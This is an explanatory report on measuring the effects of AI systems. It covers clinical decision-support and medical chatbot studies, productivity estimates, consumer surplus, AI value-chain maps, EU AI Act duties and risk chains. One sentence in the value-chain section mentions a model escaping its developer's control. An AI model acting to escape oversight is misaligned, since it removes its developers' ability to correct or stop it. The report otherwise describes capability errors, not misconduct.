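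Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert recommended checking the heart, Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. The early steps of the chain all worked, but any gain in the child's health may take years to show. One case can't show how often this happens, and Njeri finds only about half of the recommendations helpful.

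Both studies tested GPT-4o, an old model by the standards of late 2026. In its red alerts, 92% of the advice was already safe and appropriate, which leaves a newer model little room to improve, but that figure covers only problems the tool noticed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so the signal carried almost no information. A better model could catch more of these errors, but that would help patients only if clinicians acted on the alerts, which they often failed to do with GPT-4o.

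### Good answers that users didn't get

At Penda, trained clinicians enter the information and interpret the advice. Members of the public who consult a chatbot alone have to do both. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to assess as if they were the patient. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A comparison group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

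When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they did so in 66–73% of cases, depending on the model. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The rate therefore fell first when people described the problem to the model and again when they used its reply.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions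 that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The comparison group did better at naming conditions and about the same at choosing what to do. The second result matters more, because someone who goes to the right hospital has made the right decision even if they can't name their condition. The models could help less with that choice, since they were right only 56.3% of the time when working alone.

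Tests without human participants failed to reveal the problem. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

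The participants were not ill, and the data come from August to October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but they can still fail even when no user is involved. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health in which Ramaswamy and colleagues supplied the cases. In over half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeking care within a day or two instead of immediately.

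### Choosing what to measure

An assessor can use these cases to plan measurements before a system goes into use.

1. Decide where the benefit should appear. Coiera gives the example of video appointments that replace visits to a doctor who already provides good care. The right test is whether patients travel less and their health gets no worse. For a tool that is supposed to prevent treatment failures, fewer journeys would prove nothing.

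2. Pick one unit, such as a patient visit, and follow it through every step. For each visit, record whether an alert appeared, whether the clinician opened it, what changed, and how the patient did. The Dutch audit mixed reports, repeated selections and goals, which is why its conversion rates are hard to trust.

3. Collect the same measurements where people work without the system. A hidden log like Penda's can do this for alerts and decisions. If the assessor assigns staff at random, it is best to balance the two groups within each workplace and check that they see similar numbers of patients there.

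4. At each step, use at least one measure that the system can't improve simply by changing the paperwork. For a tool that helps write notes, that could be the medicines a pharmacy hands out. It also helps to have experts examine some cases in which the system raised no alarm, since a review of alerts alone can't find what it missed.

5. Work out how many cases the outcome requires. If 32,000 patients are too many, measure the last step that is common enough, and look for separate evidence that it affects the outcome. More infants with low oxygen levels receiving oxygen would be a convincing result of this kind. Longer notes would not. The assessor should still count deaths and serious harm, even though a small study can't rule out a rare danger.

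6. Find the step with the largest avoidable loss and ask the people there what went wrong. As Gude and colleagues point out, a log can show that a doctor declined an alert, but it takes an interview to learn that the patient had refused the drug.

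## Adding up the gains across an economy and seeing who keeps them

A tool that saves a clerk ten minutes adds little to national output if few people do the same task, but a lot if millions do. Economists therefore weight the saving on each task by the task's share of the economy. They usually report the result as a rise in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

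### Acemoglu's multiplication

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) derives the best-known estimate of this kind, which dates from 2024, from *Hulten's theorem*. Under this theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, national productivity rises by the task's share of the economy times the proportion by which its cost falls. If an economy spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping and bookkeeping becomes 20% cheaper, the same output costs $1 less, so productivity rises by about 1%. The theorem is accurate when changes are small and prices reflect what things are worth to buyers.

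Acemoglu took the inputs from early studies:

1. *Share of tasks exposed.* Eloundou and colleagues had estimated in 2023 which tasks AI could speed up. Weighted by their importance in the economy, these came to 19.9%.
2. *Share worth automating.* Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that software would be cheaper than workers for 23% of exposed work. 19.9% × 23% is about 4.6% of the economy.
3. *Cost saved per task.* One experiment on writing had found a gain of 40% and another on customer support 14%. Their average is 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.
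4. *Productivity.* 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn and to judge, and he expected smaller gains from harder ones.

The inputs are now out of date. Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models.

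### The same sum with newer inputs

In November 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average estimated saving was 80%. Anthropic then applied Hulten's theorem, assuming no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations and universal adoption within ten years. It calculated an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth.

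These figures imply that the tasks would account for about 11% of wages if every task had the average saving. Anthropic measures gains in logarithms, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years is 0.178 on the same scale, and 0.178 ÷ 1.61 is about 0.11. The next table puts the two new inputs into Acemoglu's multiplication.

| Inputs | Share of the economy | Labour saved | TFP gain over ten years |
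|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Anthropic's saving only | 4.6% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's share only | 11% | 27% | 1.6% |
| Both | 11% | 80% | 4.7% |

The larger saving matters slightly more here than the wider coverage, but it has little room left to grow, since no task can save more than 100% of its labour. Coverage could still grow several times over. A January 2026 report by Anthropic repeats the calculation with a million conversations and varies the assumptions:

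| Assumption | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Tasks seen at least 200 times | 1.8 |
| Savings reduced by Claude's failure rate | 1.0–1.2 |
| Tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest of the job | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both of these reductions | 0.6–0.8 |
| Workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2–2.6 |
| Tasks seen at least 15 times | About 5 |

The last row differs from the first only in how many tasks count, and its result is nearly three times as large, so coverage is the input to examine first. Anthropic chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the second calculation doesn't independently confirm the first. Neither cut-off is obviously right. Fifteen conversations in a million show that somebody has tried AI on a task, but not that everyone in that occupation uses it.

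The 80% figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole. It leaves out time spent checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known durations and calls them only slightly worse than the developers' own. Claude was only slightly worse at ranking the tasks by duration (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but the gap was wider for the logarithm of the times (0.46 against 0.67). The test also covered only how long work takes, not how much time AI saves, which the developers in METR's study misjudged.

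Other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts TFP 1.5% higher by 2035. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

### Weak links

Anthropic's own TFP figure adds up to about 11% over the decade, more than twice the 4.7% above. Most of the difference comes from counting an 80% saving as 1.61 instead of 0.80, which matters a lot when savings are large.

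Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week, ten of them preparing lessons, and AI cuts those ten hours to two. The same work now takes 32 hours, a productivity gain of 25%. The logarithmic formula gives about 50%. That would be right if the school had a good use for many more lesson plans, so that preparation kept its share of spending as it got cheaper. If preparation took no time, the teacher's gain would be 33%, but the formula would give an infinite gain.

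Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 1 the logarithmic formula is correct. Below 1, the tasks that don't improve become *weak links* that limit the whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while the amount of every other task stays the same:

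output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ | Gain from automating software (2% of GDP) | Gain from automating a third of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The third of GDP stands for all the work that people could do remotely at a computer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which perfect automation of that work would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). This estimate is too low in one respect, because it is based on everyone who used to do those tasks staying idle. If they moved into care work or construction, output would rise further.

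Weak links also explain why growth depends so much on how many tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

### New tasks and faster research

Acemoglu's multiplication starts from a fixed list of existing tasks, so it can't include new work that AI makes possible, and it also leaves out faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about the whole economic impact of AI can't set aside the most important channels at the start. Anthropic also leaves out research, though it acknowledges that innovation drives growth.

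The omission can be large because a cheaper task saves money once, while a new idea can raise productivity wherever people use it. Suppose a country spends 3% of its output on research and AI halves the cost. Hulten's theorem gives a one-off gain of 1.5%. If the country spends the savings on more research, and this raises productivity growth from 1% to 1.2% a year, the gain from faster growth passes 1.5% in the eighth year and keeps growing.

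New tasks are not always an improvement, though. Acemoglu gives the example of designing algorithms that manipulate people online. This work can earn revenue and so add to GDP while leaving people worse off.

Research also has weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In one version, machines improve by 3.6% a year relative to workers, as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve by 9.5% a year relative to workers, as they have in the computer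 industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do. The dispute is therefore more about how long each weak link will last than about whether weak links exist.

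History can't settle that, and the historical measurements are sensitive to their assumptions. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage in private business falls from 3.6% to 0.1%. The slow path is a reasonable picture of what happens if AI spreads like earlier machines, but it gives little reason to rule out the fast path.

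### Value created and value captured

Productivity estimates don't show who gains. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to a user and costs its supplier $5 to run.

| Price | User keeps | Supplier keeps | Value created | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $15 | $45 | $20 |
| Free | $50 | −$5 | $45 | $0 |

The user's share of the value is the *consumer surplus*, the most the user would pay minus the price. Changing the price moves value between the two parties but doesn't change the total, as long as the user keeps using the chatbot. In both rows, revenue differs from the value created.

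GDP has a similar gap, because it values goods and services at their market prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most generative AI tools are free or close to it, so the benefit to their users hardly appears in GDP. GDP can even fall when people become better off. If someone who used to pay $200 a year for tax advice gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, that person is $200 better off, but measured spending on tax advice falls by $200. GDP also counts a new data centre as investment when a company builds it, whether or not the models run there help anyone.

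To measure what GDP misses, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. Plotting the share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average monthly value per user. Multiplying that value by the number of users and by 12 gives the yearly surplus.

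| Survey | Average value per user per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly lower than in March | More than in March | $183 billion |

The 2024 row comes from a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025) quotes their total and puts it at about 0.33% of American GDP. The last row comes from *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that tracks the estimate. The value per user was the same in the first two surveys, so the first increase in the total comes entirely from counting more users.

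Users vary widely in how much they value AI. In March 2026, half would have given it up for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that level, the surplus would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. At the other end, 12% refused even $500. The researchers count each of them at $500, which contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average. Only about 270 people can have seen the $500 offer, so nearly half of the estimate depends on a few dozen refusals. Some of those people may need far more than $500, which would make the estimate too low. Others may have refused because the offer was hypothetical.

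Survey respondents have to imagine a month with search engines and colleagues but no AI, so the question does include a counterfactual. But their answers measure only what they believe AI is worth to them. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may still value the chatbot highly, and the survey leaves out harm to anyone else.

### What suppliers earn

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. They cite an estimate, which they trace to a forecast by the research firm Gartner, that consumers worldwide paid the main suppliers $14.2 billion in 2025. That is at most 11% of the combined total of those payments and the $116 billion surplus for that July, before subtracting the suppliers' costs. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a similar comparison for 2024, of $97 billion in surplus with about $7 billion in American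 revenue. Both comparisons fit the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century.

Suppliers keep so little partly because they compete with each other. The survey asks about losing every AI tool at once, but a user who loses only one chatbot can switch to another, so no single supplier can charge close to the full value.

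The chip maker Nvidia is in a much stronger position. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would yield $261 billion in profit, more than the estimated yearly surplus of all American chatbot users combined. A comparison that counts only what consumers pay for chatbots leaves out this profit, because Nvidia earns it from other companies.

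The two figures still aren't shares of the same total. Nvidia sells worldwide, and its chips also serve business uses that the consumer survey doesn't measure. Its customers will use the chips for years, and they buy many of them in the hope of future sales. Nvidia can therefore collect its profit before any user benefits, and if the demand never comes, the companies that bought the chips and their investors bear the loss.

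Nvidia's gross margin supports the same conclusion. About $75 of every $100 in sales remains after the direct cost of the products. This is strong evidence that Nvidia keeps a large part of what its customers spend, and that they can't easily buy an equivalent chip elsewhere. It is very weak evidence about outcomes, because a chip sells for the same price whether the buyer uses it to forecast monsoons or to write phishing messages.

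An assessor who adds up the reported revenues of all the firms in an industry chain will count the same money more than once. Suppose a user pays an app $20, the app pays a model developer $12, the developer pays a cloud company $8, and the cloud company spends $4 of that on chips. The four firms report $44 of revenue from a single $20 sale. GDP avoids this by counting only the value each firm adds.

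Adding the consumer surplus to the productivity estimates would also count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the people surveyed in March 2026 use AI for work, and they may value it partly because it saves them time there. An assessor who wants a single total should first separate personal use from use at work. The total is the surplus from personal use, plus the gains at work (however workers, employers and customers share them), plus suppliers' profits on sales to users, minus the harm to everyone else.

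## Mapping who supplies an AI system and who answers for it

An assessor needs a map of the parties in an industry chain to work out which of them could have prevented a mistake and which has to put it right, because revenues only show which firms get paid. Researchers draw these maps in several ways, and the choice affects who appears on the map and who seems responsible.

The maps below all describe one invented product, a customer-service chatbot on a shoe retailer's website. A small software company, the vendor, sells the chatbot to the retailer. The vendor has no AI model of its own, so it pays a cloud company for access to one that another firm developed. It adds written instructions and a copy of the retailer's help pages. The chatbot tells Smith, a customer, that he has 60 days to return his shoes. The retailer had cut the limit to 30 days, but the vendor's copy of the help pages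 still gave the old one.

### Layers of supply

The simplest map stacks suppliers in layers. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's version has layers for infrastructure (chips and cloud platforms), models and applications. On this map, the chatbot depends on a chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer, while the vendor and the retailer are both in the applications layer.

This map shows dependence well because the vendor can count its alternatives at each layer. If three developers offer a suitable model but all three run on one firm's chips, switching developers won't protect the vendor from a chip shortage. Governments can also use the layers to see what their policies neglect. The Bennett Institute notes that industrial policy has focused on chips and computing capacity, and that few national strategies deal with competition or pricing in cloud markets.

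Layers are less useful for assigning responsibility. The wrong deadline is a fault in the application layer, but that layer contains both the retailer, which changed its policy, and the vendor, which kept the old page. A large firm can also occupy several layers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of Microsoft, which sells Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model, and runs a cloud service that hosts other firms' models.

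The number of layers is partly a choice. *AI Ecosystem and Value Chain* (Billones, Lauresta and colleagues, 2025) uses five: hardware, data management, foundational AI, advanced capabilities and delivery. It gives data its own layer, while the Bennett Institute treats data as a complement to all the layers, so an outdated help page has an obvious place only in the five-layer map.

### Stages split among organisations

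*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) divides up the work of developing AI rather than the industry. It lists seven stages, which different organisations can carry out.

| Stage | Who does it for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | The vendor |
| Data collection and preparation | The model developer and firms that sell it data |
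| Model training | The model developer |
| Model retraining | The model developer, or the vendor if the developer offers this as a service |
| Testing and evaluation | The developer tests the model, and the vendor tests the chatbot |
| Integration into software | The vendor |
| Deployment | The retailer |

Engler and Renda also describe seven common ways of splitting these stages. The chatbot is closest to their Type 3, in which one firm trains a system and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. If the vendor bought a copy of the model and trained it further on shoppers' questions, the arrangement would be Type 6.

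Whether a vendor owns a copy of the model or rents access to it affects who can find and fix a fault. A vendor with its own copy can examine and change the model, while one that rents can only send inputs and read outputs, and fees or request caps may limit even that.

In some arrangements, no single firm can evaluate and correct the whole system. Engler and Renda's example is software that American colleges use to set tuition prices. The company that writes the code never sees a college's data, and the college has little access to the code. Engler and Renda also recommend that the law discourage API access to general-purpose models for high-risk uses, because the firm selling the final product can't fully observe or control it.

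That argument is sound for inspecting the model, but a vendor can learn a lot by testing a rented model on the cases that matter to its customers. A ban on renting might leave the vendor with a weaker model. The final AI Act allows renting and requires suppliers to help the firms that build high-risk systems.

The stage map ends at deployment, so it leaves out the outdated help page, which became wrong after the chatbot went into use. Engler and Renda also leave firms that only collect data out of their seven types, because the draft Act placed no duties directly on them. That makes sense for a guide to the draft, but a map that omits firms because they have no duties can't be used to check whether the law has overlooked anyone.

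### A network with flows in both directions

*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024) argues that regulators and researchers wrongly treat "supply chain" and "value chain" as synonyms. It describes a supply chain as a series of one-way deliveries that ends with the consumer, and a value chain as a recurring pattern of exchange within a larger network. Resources move up, down and across a value chain, and the people involved may value the same exchange differently.

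For the chatbot, answers travel down from the model to Smith, while money and Smith's questions travel up. The vendor can use the questions to improve the chatbot. Mapping flows in both directions also makes it easier to notice a missing one. The retailer sent its help pages when the vendor set up the chatbot, but the two firms never arranged for the retailer to send later changes to them. That missing flow explains the wrong deadline better than the layers or the stages do.

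The two terms are less distinct than Attard-Frost and Widder suggest, since supply chain managers also track payments, orders and returned goods. A map is more useful if it includes these return flows, whichever term its author uses.

Attard-Frost and Widder's more important point is that software maps omit physical resources and labour. Most industry accounts and much policy research cover data, models, code and computing services. Attard-Frost and Widder add the minerals in the chips, the energy and water that data centres use, and the hardware that companies throw away. They also add labour. The stage map includes data preparation but not the people who do it, such as the workers at the firm Sama in Kenya to whom OpenAI outsourced data labelling. Many of these workers suffered psychological harm and were underpaid.

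Attard-Frost and Widder criticize EU and Canadian lawmakers for setting no requirements on hardware. The final AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, but sets no limit on it.

Attard-Frost and Widder reviewed 67 sources to show how many concerns the approach can cover. They started from an existing typology with six types of benefit and eight types of harm, listed the parties and activities connected with each concern, and searched until they could illustrate the whole list. The cases include Clearview AI, which collected billions of images from websites for facial recognition, and the 2023 strikes by American screenwriters and actors. Because the sources were chosen as illustrations, the review can show who was involved in a kind of harm, but not how common or serious it is. Attard-Frost and Widder say that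 the sample is not exhaustive or statistically representative. They also set aside concerns about superintelligence as speculative, so their map doesn't help identify who could stop a model that escapes its developer's control.

A network also has no obvious boundary, because the chip maker buys machines from a firm that in turn buys parts. One workable rule is to follow a flow only as far as the decision under review could change it. For example, a developer's decision to build a new data centre might affect a mine, but a retailer's choice of chatbot hardly will.

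### Lorente's triple helix

Lorente complains that nobody has developed the "AI value chain" as carefully as Porter developed the original value chain. Lorente adds that people often confuse it with the *machine learning value chain*, the steps by which a business fits machine learning into its operations.

Definitions of the AI value chain do exist, so the complaint is about their depth. Engler and Renda define it as an organisational process, while Attard-Frost and Widder define it as a structure of exchange, which supports Lorente's view that the concept is unsettled. However, Engler and Renda wanted to find out who should comply with a law, which doesn't require a theory of value. The lack of such a theory becomes a problem when somebody uses their map to decide who benefits.

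Lorente proposes a *triple helix* of data, architecture (the algorithms) and compute (processing power and its hardware). AI arises where these strands meet, in a particular social and political setting. The strands develop in parallel, so the parties don't always form a line in which each supplies the next. For example, Microsoft gave OpenAI exclusive computing resources and received privileged access to its technology, so each firm supplied the other.

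Lorente then sets out a method in three phases. An *ontology* lists the parties and their relationships at one moment, a *kinematic* account traces how these have changed, and a *dynamic* account covers the forces behind the changes, such as funding or a shortage of chips. Lorente aims to include value that nobody sells. The telegraph, for example, earned money for its owners but also let people coordinate clocks around the world.

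To test whether the helix shows who gains, suppose the retailer pays the vendor $10,000 a month, and the vendor spends $4,000 of it on the model. The $4,000 buys data, architecture and compute together. The strands don't show how the model developer, the cloud company and the chip maker divide this money, because each strand represents an input rather than a company, and one company may own parts of all three. As with the price of chatbots, the split depends largely on how easily each party can replace the others.

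The helix still helps show who has bargaining power, since the owner of the scarcest strand is likely to have the strongest position. This fits Nvidia's large profits. Following the data strand can also reveal gains that don't appear on any invoice. For example, the developer may be able to learn from thousands of shoppers' conversations.

Lorente concedes that the helix alone can't explain how anyone creates or captures value, and uses the three phases to explain it. But the paper doesn't work through a case with actual payments. The helix is therefore a better guide than a map of stages to where to look for gains, but it is no better for measuring them. To measure gains, an assessor still needs to know the payments, the costs and each party's alternatives.

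### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns legal duties according to roles in the industry. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. Firms that provide general-purpose models have separate duties. Much stricter rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement among these areas.

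| Role | For the chatbot | Main duties already in force | Further duties if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model developer | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, and have a copyright policy | Agree in writing what help it will give the system provider |
| System provider | The vendor | Make sure that shoppers know they are dealing with AI | Manage risks, check data quality, test accuracy, keep records and demonstrate compliance |
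| Deployer | The retailer | Help its staff learn about AI, as the vendor must too | Follow the instructions, keep records and watch for serious incidents |

A shoe shop's chatbot is not high-risk under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the vendor has had a duty to tell shoppers that they are dealing with AI, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Who answers for the wrong return deadline depends on consumer law and on the contract between the retailer and the vendor, not on the Act.

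The roles also affect who supervises the chatbot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The vendor rents its model from an unrelated firm, so a national authority supervises the chatbot while the Commission supervises the model. A fault in how the model and the vendor's software interact may require the two regulators to work together. If the model developer sold the same chatbot itself, the AI Office would supervise both.

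### When a modifier becomes a provider

Suppose the retailer now starts using the chatbot to sort job applications. Article 25 of the Act lists three ways in which another party can take on a provider's duties, as summarised by the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
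- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Employment is a high-risk area, so the retailer becomes a provider even though it wrote no code. It must then assess and document a system whose model it has never examined.

The original provider partly determines what counts as a substantial modification. Engler and Renda noticed that the draft let the provider specify in its own assessment which changes would count, giving it some control over when its customers took on its duties. The final definition still depends on whether the provider planned for the change in its initial assessment.

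After the change of purpose, the vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but the 2026 amendments specify that it must give the retailer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A firm that doesn't cooperate now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms.

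The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will probably add this to their terms. This is fair to a vendor that never wanted its chatbot to judge job applicants, and it gives the retailer a reason not to use it that way. But if the retailer does so anyway, it becomes the system's provider and may not have the documents it needs to check for errors that affect applicants.

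Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools, services and components to agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. The only exemption is for tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose models, that a supplier offers the public under a free and open-source licence.

Schnurr shows why such agreements may be hard to obtain. A firm that rents a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer. An agent can also connect to outside services while running. If the retailer's hiring tool looks up applicants on a search engine, the search company may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system. Its service isn't open-source, even if it is free to use. The amendments added AI models to the list of supplies but did not resolve this problem.

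Schnurr also warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses if their duties seem uncertain or excessive. This is plausible, and it could deprive patients of a useful medical system. But Microsoft and Apple gave support or input to the series the paper appears in, and both have an interest in lighter duties for suppliers.

None of the duties in Article 25 applies yet. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A private firm's system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. A retailer that introduces its hiring tool before December 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain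 and on substantial modification.

### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, covers more of the network in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* describes it as a voluntary framework that runs from mineral extraction and data sourcing to the effects on end users. The framework has six steps, according to Bradley's *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (2026). In the OECD's general approach to due diligence, a firm adopts a policy, identifies harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports what it has done, and helps repair damage.

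Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that the guidance helps firms apply the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Those guidelines distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it through a business relationship. This suits a long chain better than looking for one responsible firm. If a contractor underpays the people who label data for the model, the vendor hasn't caused the harm but is linked to it. The vendor should use what influence it has, for example by asking the developer about labellers' pay before renewing the contract. A small vendor may get no answer, but a large cloud company probably would.

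OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the final text a useful resource but criticizes it for failing to identify many human and environmental risks. This matters because a firm can complete all six steps and still miss a harm it never thought to look for. Each participating government runs an office that takes complaints about breaches of the underlying guidelines, but these offices mainly mediate and can't impose fines.

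### Listing parties, flows and duties

An assessor can combine the maps into one list for a single use of an AI system.

1. Write down the use, its stated purpose and the date. A new purpose can move legal duties from one firm to another.

2. List the firms named in contracts and invoices. Then check the system's logs for outside services that it contacts while running. The layers help to find missing suppliers and the stages help to find missing tasks, but add a stage for updates after launch.

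3. For each pair of parties that deal with each other, record what moves in each direction, including data, money, work, materials and reports of faults. Note anything that should move but doesn't.

4. Find the people who are affected but never use the system. Trace each input back to the people who produced it, and each output forward to the people it describes, replaces or disadvantages. These people won't appear in the list of user accounts, so ask unions, local residents and complaints staff as well.

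5. Record legal duties, contract terms and voluntary commitments separately. Give the date on which each takes effect and say who can enforce it.

6. For each likely fault, name the party that would notice it, the party that could fix it and the party that has to. If these are different, check that a report can get from one to the next.

For the chatbot, the fourth and fifth steps might produce the following entries for people who don't use it.

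| People | What they contribute or bear | What they get | Who answers to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers of the training text | Their work | Often no payment | The model developer, under copyright law |
| Data labellers | Labour, sometimes with disturbing material | Wages | Their employer by law, and the developer mostly through voluntary commitments |
| Residents near the data centre | Demand on local water and electricity | Some jobs and tax revenue | The data centre's owner, under planning and environmental law |
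| The retailer's call-centre staff | Answers that went into the help pages | Fewer routine calls, or fewer jobs | The retailer, under employment law |
| A cardholder whose details a thief used | Personal data in the order records | Perhaps a quicker refund | The retailer, under data protection law |

For the wrong return deadline, the sixth step involves three parties. Smith is likely to notice the mistake first, when the retailer rejects his return. The vendor can correct the chatbot, but only the retailer knows when its policy changes. The two firms could prevent a repeat with a contract term that requires the retailer to send the vendor every policy change before it takes effect, and the vendor to update the chatbot by that date.

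## Tracing harm along the same steps

An AI system can cause harm through the same steps that produce its benefits, so an assessor can trace both with much the same tools.

### Building a risk chain

A *risk chain* starts with a source of danger, followed by the people exposed to it, the event that affects them, and the resulting harm. Each step has a probability, like a conversion rate, but the assessor wants it to be low. A *safeguard* is anything that lowers one of these probabilities.

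Matsumoto and Ema (2020) present an early version for AI services in *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services*. They sort the causes of harm into three layers, which are the AI system, the firm that provides the service, and the user. In their invented example, a company uses a model to screen job applications. The model marks each application as a pass or a fail and highlights the keywords that influenced the result, and a recruiter then decides. They consider the risk that the model makes wrong predictions about people of a particular country, race, gender or age. Their chain has eleven factors, from unbalanced training data to a recruiter who fails to correct an unfair result, and they suggest controls for each.

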